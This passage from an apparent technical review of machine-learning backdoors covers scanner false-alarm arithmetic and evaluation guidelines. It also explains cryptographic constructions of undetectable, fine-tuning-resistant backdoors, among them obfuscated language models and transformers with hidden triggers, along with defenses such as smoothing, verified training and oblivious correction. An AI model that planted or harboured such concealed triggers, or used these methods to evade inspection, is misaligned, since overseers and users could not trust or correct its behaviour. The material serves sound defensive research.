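The attacker also has to know roughly what the user's task will be. When Yang and colleagues prepared the backdoor with photographs of faces and then adapted the model to CIFAR-10, the ASR was still 79%, but accuracy was 11.5%, little better than guessing. They also acknowledge that the attack may work less well if the user doesn't follow the supplier's scheme for matching old labels to new ones. Choosing a different scheme might be an easy precaution, though they didn't test it. They propose defending against the attack by comparing a model's behavior with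 the prompt alone, the trigger alone and both together, and by looking for anomalies across tasks. Help Net Security reported in June 2026 that security researchers had no record of the attack in deployed systems.

### What an alarm means when backdoors are rare

Even without an adaptive attacker, a detector with good published results can raise mostly false alarms when backdoors are rare. Bullwinkel and colleagues intend their language-model scanner for public model repositories, where most models are presumably clean. It caught 88% of models whose backdoor produces a fixed output and raised no false alarms, but it was tested on only 13 clean models.

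If the true false alarm rate is p, the chance of no false alarms on 13 clean models is (1 − p)¹³. This is 5% when p is about 20.6%, so the test rules out rates above about 21% with 95% confidence, but not lower rates.

Suppose a repository has 10,000 models and 1% of them have backdoors. The scanner catches 88 of the 100 backdoored models. At a false alarm rate of 20.6%, it also flags about 2,039 of the 9,900 clean ones, so only about 4% of its alarms (88 of 2,127) are correct. The table repeats the calculation for lower rates. The last column shows how many clean models a detector would have to scan without a false alarm to establish each rate with the same confidence.

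| False alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct | Clean models needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20.6% | 2,039 | 4% | 13 |
| 5% | 495 | 15% | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 47% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 90% | 2,995 |

The scanner's real false-alarm rate could be far below 20.6%, but a test on 13 clean models is too small to show it. Catching every backdoor would raise the share of correct alarms only from 4.1% to 4.7%. Testing more clean models would do more to make alarms credible, and clean models are easier to obtain than backdoored ones.

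A negative result is more informative in this example. About 0.15% of the models that pass have a backdoor, compared with 1% before the scan. This assumes that real attackers use backdoors like those in the test, but an adaptive attacker would avoid them.

### What a sound evaluation reports

This list combines Abad and colleagues' guidelines with the problems described above:

- ASR and clean accuracy together, with the same figures for the undefended model.
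- The effect on clean models. For a repair this is the accuracy lost, and for a detector it is the number of false alarms and the number of clean models tested.
- At least one large dataset and more than one family of architectures.
- An attack by someone who knows the defense, preferably not its developers, and how much accuracy or ASR the attacker gave up.
- For a new attack, a check that the defenses still catch an ordinary backdoor in the same setting.
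- How the developers chose the settings, and whether they tuned competing methods with equal care.
- The average and spread over repeated runs.
- Running time, compared with no defense on the same hardware.
- For a repair, whether brief retraining brings the backdoor back.

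## Can a backdoor be made provably undetectable?

The attacks described so far evade some defenses, but a better defense may still catch them. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find. Their proofs cover any classifier if the defender can only send queries, and two narrow types of network if the defender can read every weight. Like modern encryption, the proofs rest on an unproved assumption that nobody can solve certain mathematical problems in a reasonable time.

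### What "undetectable" means

Two sources of data are computationally indistinguishable if no efficient algorithm can tell which one a sample came from. Suppose an algorithm A receives a sample from source P or source Q and outputs 1 when it guesses P. Its advantage is

|Pr[A outputs 1 on a sample from P] − Pr[A outputs 1 on a sample from Q]|.

The advantage is 0 for random guessing and 1 for an algorithm that is always right. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of a security parameter n, such as the length of a secret key. The two sources are indistinguishable if every efficient algorithm has a negligible advantage, meaning one that eventually shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² and every other inverse power of n.

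Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the problem with a bank that hires a firm to train a classifier for loan applications. They define a backdoor by comparing three algorithms:

- **Train** is the honest procedure and returns a classifier h.
- **Backdoor** returns a classifier h̃ and a secret key.
- **Activate** uses the key to turn any application x into a very similar one, x′, for which h̃ gives the opposite decision.

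With Activate, the firm could sell rejected applicants a list of tiny changes that guarantee approval, such as different last digits in the requested amount. Unlike a patch, these changes may differ for each applicant.

The backdoor is undetectable if the classifiers from Train and Backdoor are indistinguishable. For black-box undetectability, the defender's algorithm can only query the classifier. For white-box undetectability, it receives the classifier's full description, including all the weights. A backdoor can also be non-replicable, which means that seeing altered applications doesn't help someone who lacks the key make new ones.

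These definitions compare two ways of producing a model. They don't cover a defender who has a model's original weights and can subtract them.

### A signature check beside the classifier

The construction that works for any classifier uses digital signatures. The owner of a private key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Someone without the private key cannot feasibly produce a valid signature, even after seeing many signed messages.

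The firm divides each application into three parts: the main content w, one bit y for the desired decision, and n further bits σ. The backdoored classifier is

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise,

where 1 means approval and −1 means rejection. To get an application approved, the firm sets y to 0, signs (w, 0) and writes the signature into the last n bits. If those bits are low-order digits spread over many fields, the application hardly changes. It does need enough such digits to hold a signature.

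h̃ and h differ only on inputs with a valid signature, so a defender can't find a query that reveals the backdoor without forging a signature. Having the weights doesn't help, because they contain only the public key. Trigger inversion therefore can't recover this backdoor, although it may find other weaknesses in the classifier. Even after catching a thousand signed applications, the bank couldn't produce a new one.

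Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a simpler version in which the network compares the signs of its input values with a secret pattern of n bits. For any given input, a randomly chosen pattern matches with probability 2⁻ⁿ, or about one in 10³⁰ for n = 100, so ordinary testing would almost certainly not reveal the backdoor. But anyone who reads the pattern in the weights can use the backdoor too, which the signature prevents.

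A reviewer who reads the weights might also discover the signature version, because its check is a separate computation beside the classifier. The reviewer could then remove the check. Goldwasser and colleagues designed a signature check that fits into four layers and looks more like an ordinary network, but they couldn't prove that it would go unnoticed.

### A secret direction in the random numbers

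To hide a backdoor from someone who reads the weights, Goldwasser and colleagues turned to random Fourier features, a method that Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007. It produces a network with one hidden layer:

h(x) = sgn(Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ))).

Here sgn gives the sign of the sum, and ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the inner product of the input x with a vector gᵢ. The trainer draws each gᵢ from a standard normal distribution in d dimensions and each bᵢ uniformly between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only the output weights wᵢ.

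A dishonest trainer changes only how the gᵢ are drawn. They choose a secret vector k as the key, then draw each gᵢ so that ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ is almost exactly a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input then reverses the sign of every cosine, because it shifts each one by half a turn plus some full turns that make no difference. For example, if ⟨g, x⟩ + b = 0.1, the cosine is cos(0.2π) = 0.81. If ⟨g, k⟩ = 3.5, adding the key gives cos(7.2π) = −0.81. Because every term in the sum changes sign, so does the decision. The inner products are only approximately half-integers, so the proof assumes that the original sum isn't extremely close to zero.

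The altered gᵢ lie in thin parallel layers, which researchers call Gaussian pancakes. For an input with 10,000 values, the key could change 100 of them and have a length of 20. The layers would then be a twentieth of a standard deviation apart, close enough that the vectors have almost the same variance along the secret direction as along any other. The spectral signatures method, which tests for a direction of unusually high variance, would therefore not detect them.

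### Why a detector would solve a lattice problem

The proof relies on a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE), which Bruna, Regev and colleagues introduced in 2021. The solver receives pairs (y, z), where y comes from a standard bell curve in d dimensions. In one case, z is a random number between 0 and 1. In the other,

z = γ⟨y, s⟩ + e (mod 1),

where s is a secret direction of length 1, e is a little bell-curve noise, and "mod 1" keeps only the fractional part. The solver has to tell the two cases apart. If we keep only the pairs from the second case with z very close to 1/2, their y vectors form Gaussian pancakes, and γs is the key.

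Bruna and colleagues proved that, with suitable noise and γ at least 2√d, this is as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in a lattice. A lattice is the grid of points reached by adding whole-number multiples of some starting vectors. Cryptographers believe this lattice problem is hard even for quantum computers, and they base new encryption standards on similar problems.

Now suppose someone had an efficient detector for the backdoor. They could use it to solve CLWE:

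1. Take a set of vectors that are either ordinary bell-curve samples or pancakes.
2. Use them as the gᵢ of a network, draw the bᵢ at random and train the output weights honestly.
3. Run the detector on the network. Ordinary vectors produce exactly what Train would have produced, and pancakes produce exactly what Backdoor would have produced, so the detector's answer identifies the vectors.

If the lattice assumption is true, no efficient detector exists, even if the defender also has the training data and all the random numbers the trainer claims to have used.

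However, the backdoor is easy to copy. The difference between an altered input and its original is the key, so a bank that obtained one such pair could recognize the backdoor and use it. The proof also covers only the limit as networks grow, so it doesn't guarantee security at a particular size. In the example above, the hidden problem has only 100 dimensions, because the key changes 100 values. Lattice encryption in use today relies on several hundred dimensions or more. If an attacker chooses a key that changes fewer values, the defender's problem becomes easier.

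### The ReLU version

Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a similar result for a network closer to those in common use. Its hidden units use the ReLU function to compute max(0, ⟨gᵢ, x⟩), and the network outputs "yes" if their average exceeds a threshold. The attacker draws the weight vectors gᵢ with slightly more variance along a secret direction ν that involves only a few input values. Adding a multiple of ν to the input raises the average, which can turn "no" into "yes" but cannot turn "yes" into "no".

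For an input of length 1, the average is about 0.40. If the attacker has doubled the variance along ν and adds 3ν to the input, the average rises to about 1.74. In an honest network, the same addition would raise it to 1.26, because the input is longer. The secret direction therefore strengthens a weakness the honest network already has.

The proof assumes that it is hard to detect a planted clique, which is a group of points, all linked to one another, placed in a network of random links. The resulting guarantee is weaker than the one for Fourier features. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) points out that a detector's advantage approaches zero as the network grows, but isn't negligible in the cryptographic sense. For example, someone with roughly 10,000 models from the same supplier could turn a 1% advantage into a reliable test.

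### Backdoors that fine-tuning cannot change

Goldwasser and colleagues show that the signature backdoor usually survives if a bank trains the model a little further to try to damage a backdoor it can't detect. The bank has no signed inputs, so the signature check returns "invalid" for all its data, and training doesn't change the check's weights, just as it doesn't change the weights of inactive backdoor neurons.

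"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that an attacker can make any network persist through any amount of gradient descent. The attacker places three copies of the network side by side and adds a unit that outputs the majority answer. Changing one weight slightly affects at most one copy, and the other two outvote it. The gradient of the output with respect to every weight is therefore zero, so gradient descent leaves the weights unchanged.

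A user who tried to fine-tune this model would notice that it learned nothing. The signature check alone is less conspicuous. It is still an open question whether the Fourier and ReLU backdoors can survive further training.

### Ordinary deep networks

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions. When the defender has the weights, their proofs cover only networks whose hidden layer is random and never trained, not ordinary deep networks, in which training adjusts every layer. Their results also don't apply to most of the attacks in earlier sections, which poison the training data. They write that the success of spectral defenses suggests such attacks are probably detectable.

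*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends the white-box result to any training method, provided that the supplier obfuscates the finished model. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is very hard to understand. The paper uses a strong form called indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart. The supplier converts the network into a circuit of logic gates, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a network. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that a dishonest supplier can add a backdoor to such a model that is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

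The defender has to distinguish the backdoored model from an honest model that is also obfuscated. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that firms have good reasons to obfuscate models, such as protecting trade secrets and private training data. A buyer worried about backdoors could still refuse an obfuscated model. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical and think it unlikely that white-box undetectable backdoors exist for every training method. They also describe a version for language models, which assumes a method for hiding a secret message in ordinary-looking text.

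Draguns and colleagues built a backdoor into a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, by encoding cryptographic functions in its weights. According to Eggen and colleagues, no efficient search can find an input that activates the backdoor, even with access to the weights. A scanner that looks for triggers would therefore fail, but the construction isn't fully white-box undetectable, so inspecting the weights might still reveal that a backdoor is there.

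Choudhary and colleagues claim that a backdoor in a pretrained image classifier can be made provably undetectable. Eggen and colleagues object that the proof compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original that has random noise added. As with obfuscation, the result depends on an honest supplier doing something unusual, in this case adding noise to its model.

Eggen and colleagues tried to avoid such assumptions in their attack on two common image classifiers, ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. A trained network has internal directions that separate one class from another. The attack, modeled on the ReLU construction, strengthens one of these directions in a single layer and leaves the architecture unchanged. They report high attack success rates and almost no loss of accuracy on clean inputs. Five defenses, including fine-pruning and Neural Cleanse, couldn't neutralize the backdoor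 without making the model unusable.

Eggen and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that telling the altered weights from naturally trained ones is infeasible in practice if the defender has no clean model for comparison. The ReLU proof requires weights drawn independently from a known distribution, but training makes weights depend on one another in ways nobody can describe exactly. The backdoor survived five existing defenses, which is weak support for a conjecture about all efficient tests.

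### Smoothing the input

A defender may be able to neutralize a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyze randomized smoothing of the input alone, in which the defender averages one model's answers over many copies of the input with random noise of standard deviation σ. If the answers lie between −1 and 1, the smoothed model h̄ satisfies

|h̄(x) − h̄(x′)| ≤ (e√2/σ)·‖x − x′‖.

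If σ = 10, a trigger that moves the input by a distance of 1 can change the answer by at most 0.38, since e√2 is about 3.84. This holds for any model, even one designed maliciously. But this protection can increase the average error, by up to 2Lσ√d for suitably smooth problems, where L measures how quickly the true answer changes with the input.

Goldwasser and colleagues give an example with inputs made of d binary values. Smoothing at most triples the average error and forces an attacker to change a number of values proportional to √d, but the constant of proportionality is very small. If the original error is 0.05, the input needs about nine billion values before their formula rules out a backdoor that changes just one. The proof therefore guarantees little protection at realistic input sizes, though smoothing may work better in practice because the bound isn't tight.

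The defender also has to guess how large the attacker's changes will be. An attacker who knows σ can make larger changes, or use an error-correcting code so that the signature survives the noise. Adding enough noise to stop such an attack may also make the model useless on clean inputs.

### Verifying the training

Another option is to make the supplier prove that they trained the model correctly. Cryptographers have developed protocols that let one party do a long computation and prove to another that the result is right, with much less work for the party checking it. The bank could specify the training algorithm and the data, then reject any model without a valid proof.

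This wouldn't stop the Fourier backdoor if the supplier chose the random numbers, because the supplier does the rest of the training honestly. The bank therefore has to supply the random numbers itself or require proof that the supplier drew them correctly. Several servers could also generate them together, which is safe as long as at least one server is honest.

Producing the proof takes considerably more computation than training alone. The approach also suits only a bank that needs the supplier's computing power rather than its expertise, since a bank that relies on the expertise can't specify the algorithm in advance. And if an attacker has poisoned the agreed data, even a verified training run will produce a backdoored model.

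### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare their approach to washing one's hands, which removes germs without first finding them. It comes from a method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and calculates

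P(P(x, +, u), +, P(y, −, u)).

u cancels out, so the answer is right if all three calls to P are right, which happens about 61% of the time. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes errors very rare, although the user never learns which inputs P gets wrong.

The same idea works for a model if the true function has a suitable structure. Suppose the right answer is always 3x, but a backdoored model returns 0 instead of 30 for x = 10. A defender can query the model at 4 and 6 and add the answers, 12 and 18, to get 30. The actual method for linear functions must use random points that each look like ordinary data, because the model is known to be accurate only on such data.

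The new method also works in a case where smoothing can fail. A tax authority's fraud detector might have a secret list of favored people whose returns it always accepts. The attacker can corrupt the model's answers for all inputs near a favored person's return without noticeably reducing its overall accuracy. Smoothing averages over exactly those inputs, while the new method queries the model throughout the data.

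Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that a defender with only query access to a model can correct its answers so that they are accurate on average and nearly the same whether or not the supplier planted a backdoor. Their results apply to problems whose true labels are close to a linear function, a polynomial or a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees and functions of only a few input bits.

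The method makes no assumption about the suspect model, but it requires the defender to know what structure the true function has. Nobody knows of such a structure for recognizing photographs. For example, adding the pixel values of a frog photo and a truck photo doesn't produce a picture whose label follows from the labels of the original two. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that similar techniques could work for real systems.

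### Which classes of function can be defended?

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who checks inputs while the model is in use. They describe the problem as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from some class of functions.
2. A random draw from the distribution determines the trigger x\*.
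3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* from the same class. It must differ from f at x\*, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with x\*, and has to say which.

The random trigger is essential. If the attacker could choose it, they could make the clean and backdoored cases look exactly alike.

If computing time is unlimited, the defender can succeed with near certainty only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the class's VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way.

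The defender labels some random inputs with the suspect function, learns a new function from them, and checks whether the two functions agree on the input being tested. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote, much as in partition voting. If ε is the share of inputs the attacker altered, each sample has about 1/(5ε) inputs, so it usually contains none of the altered ones. With a VC dimension of 100 and ε of one in a million, a sample has 200,000 inputs and the defender is wrong at most about 0.15% of the time. The VC dimension of a deep network is usually at least about as large as its number of weights, so for an 11-million-weight classifier this guarantee holds only if the attacker alters a tiny share of inputs.

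This general defense takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that a class of functions has an efficient defense if an efficient algorithm can learn every function in the class from examples. But they also prove that the class of all reasonably sized logic circuits has no efficient defense if indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist.

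In that proof, the clean model is an obfuscated program whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key. The attacker makes a "punctured" key, which gives the same outputs everywhere except at x\*, where it reveals nothing about the correct output. A program that uses the punctured key and has the correct answer for x\* written into it behaves exactly like the clean program, so the defender can't tell their obfuscated versions apart. The attacker then replaces the written answer with the opposite one. The defender can't detect this either, because the correct answer looks random without the original key, so a runtime filter would fail even when given the trigger.

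For some classes, defending is much faster than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about an input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf reached after 20 questions applies to only about one input in a million. An attacker who wants to change very few answers needs a deep leaf, so the defender can reject inputs that reach one. For a tree with 1,000 leaves, rejecting inputs that take 20 or more questions would wrongly reject at most about 0.1% of clean inputs and would catch nearly every backdoor that alters fewer than one input in a trillion.

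Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defense because it examines how the model reached its answer, as mechanistic anomaly detection does for neural networks. Extending it isn't simple. In their example of a backdoored logical formula, every gate receives only common combinations of inputs, so checking gates one at a time for rare activity would miss the backdoor.

Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their obfuscated circuit, though trained networks may be hard to understand in a looser sense. Their impossibility proof also assumes that the defender sees only the finished program. A defender with the original key could easily detect the trigger, so they suggest studying defenders who also have information about how the model was made.
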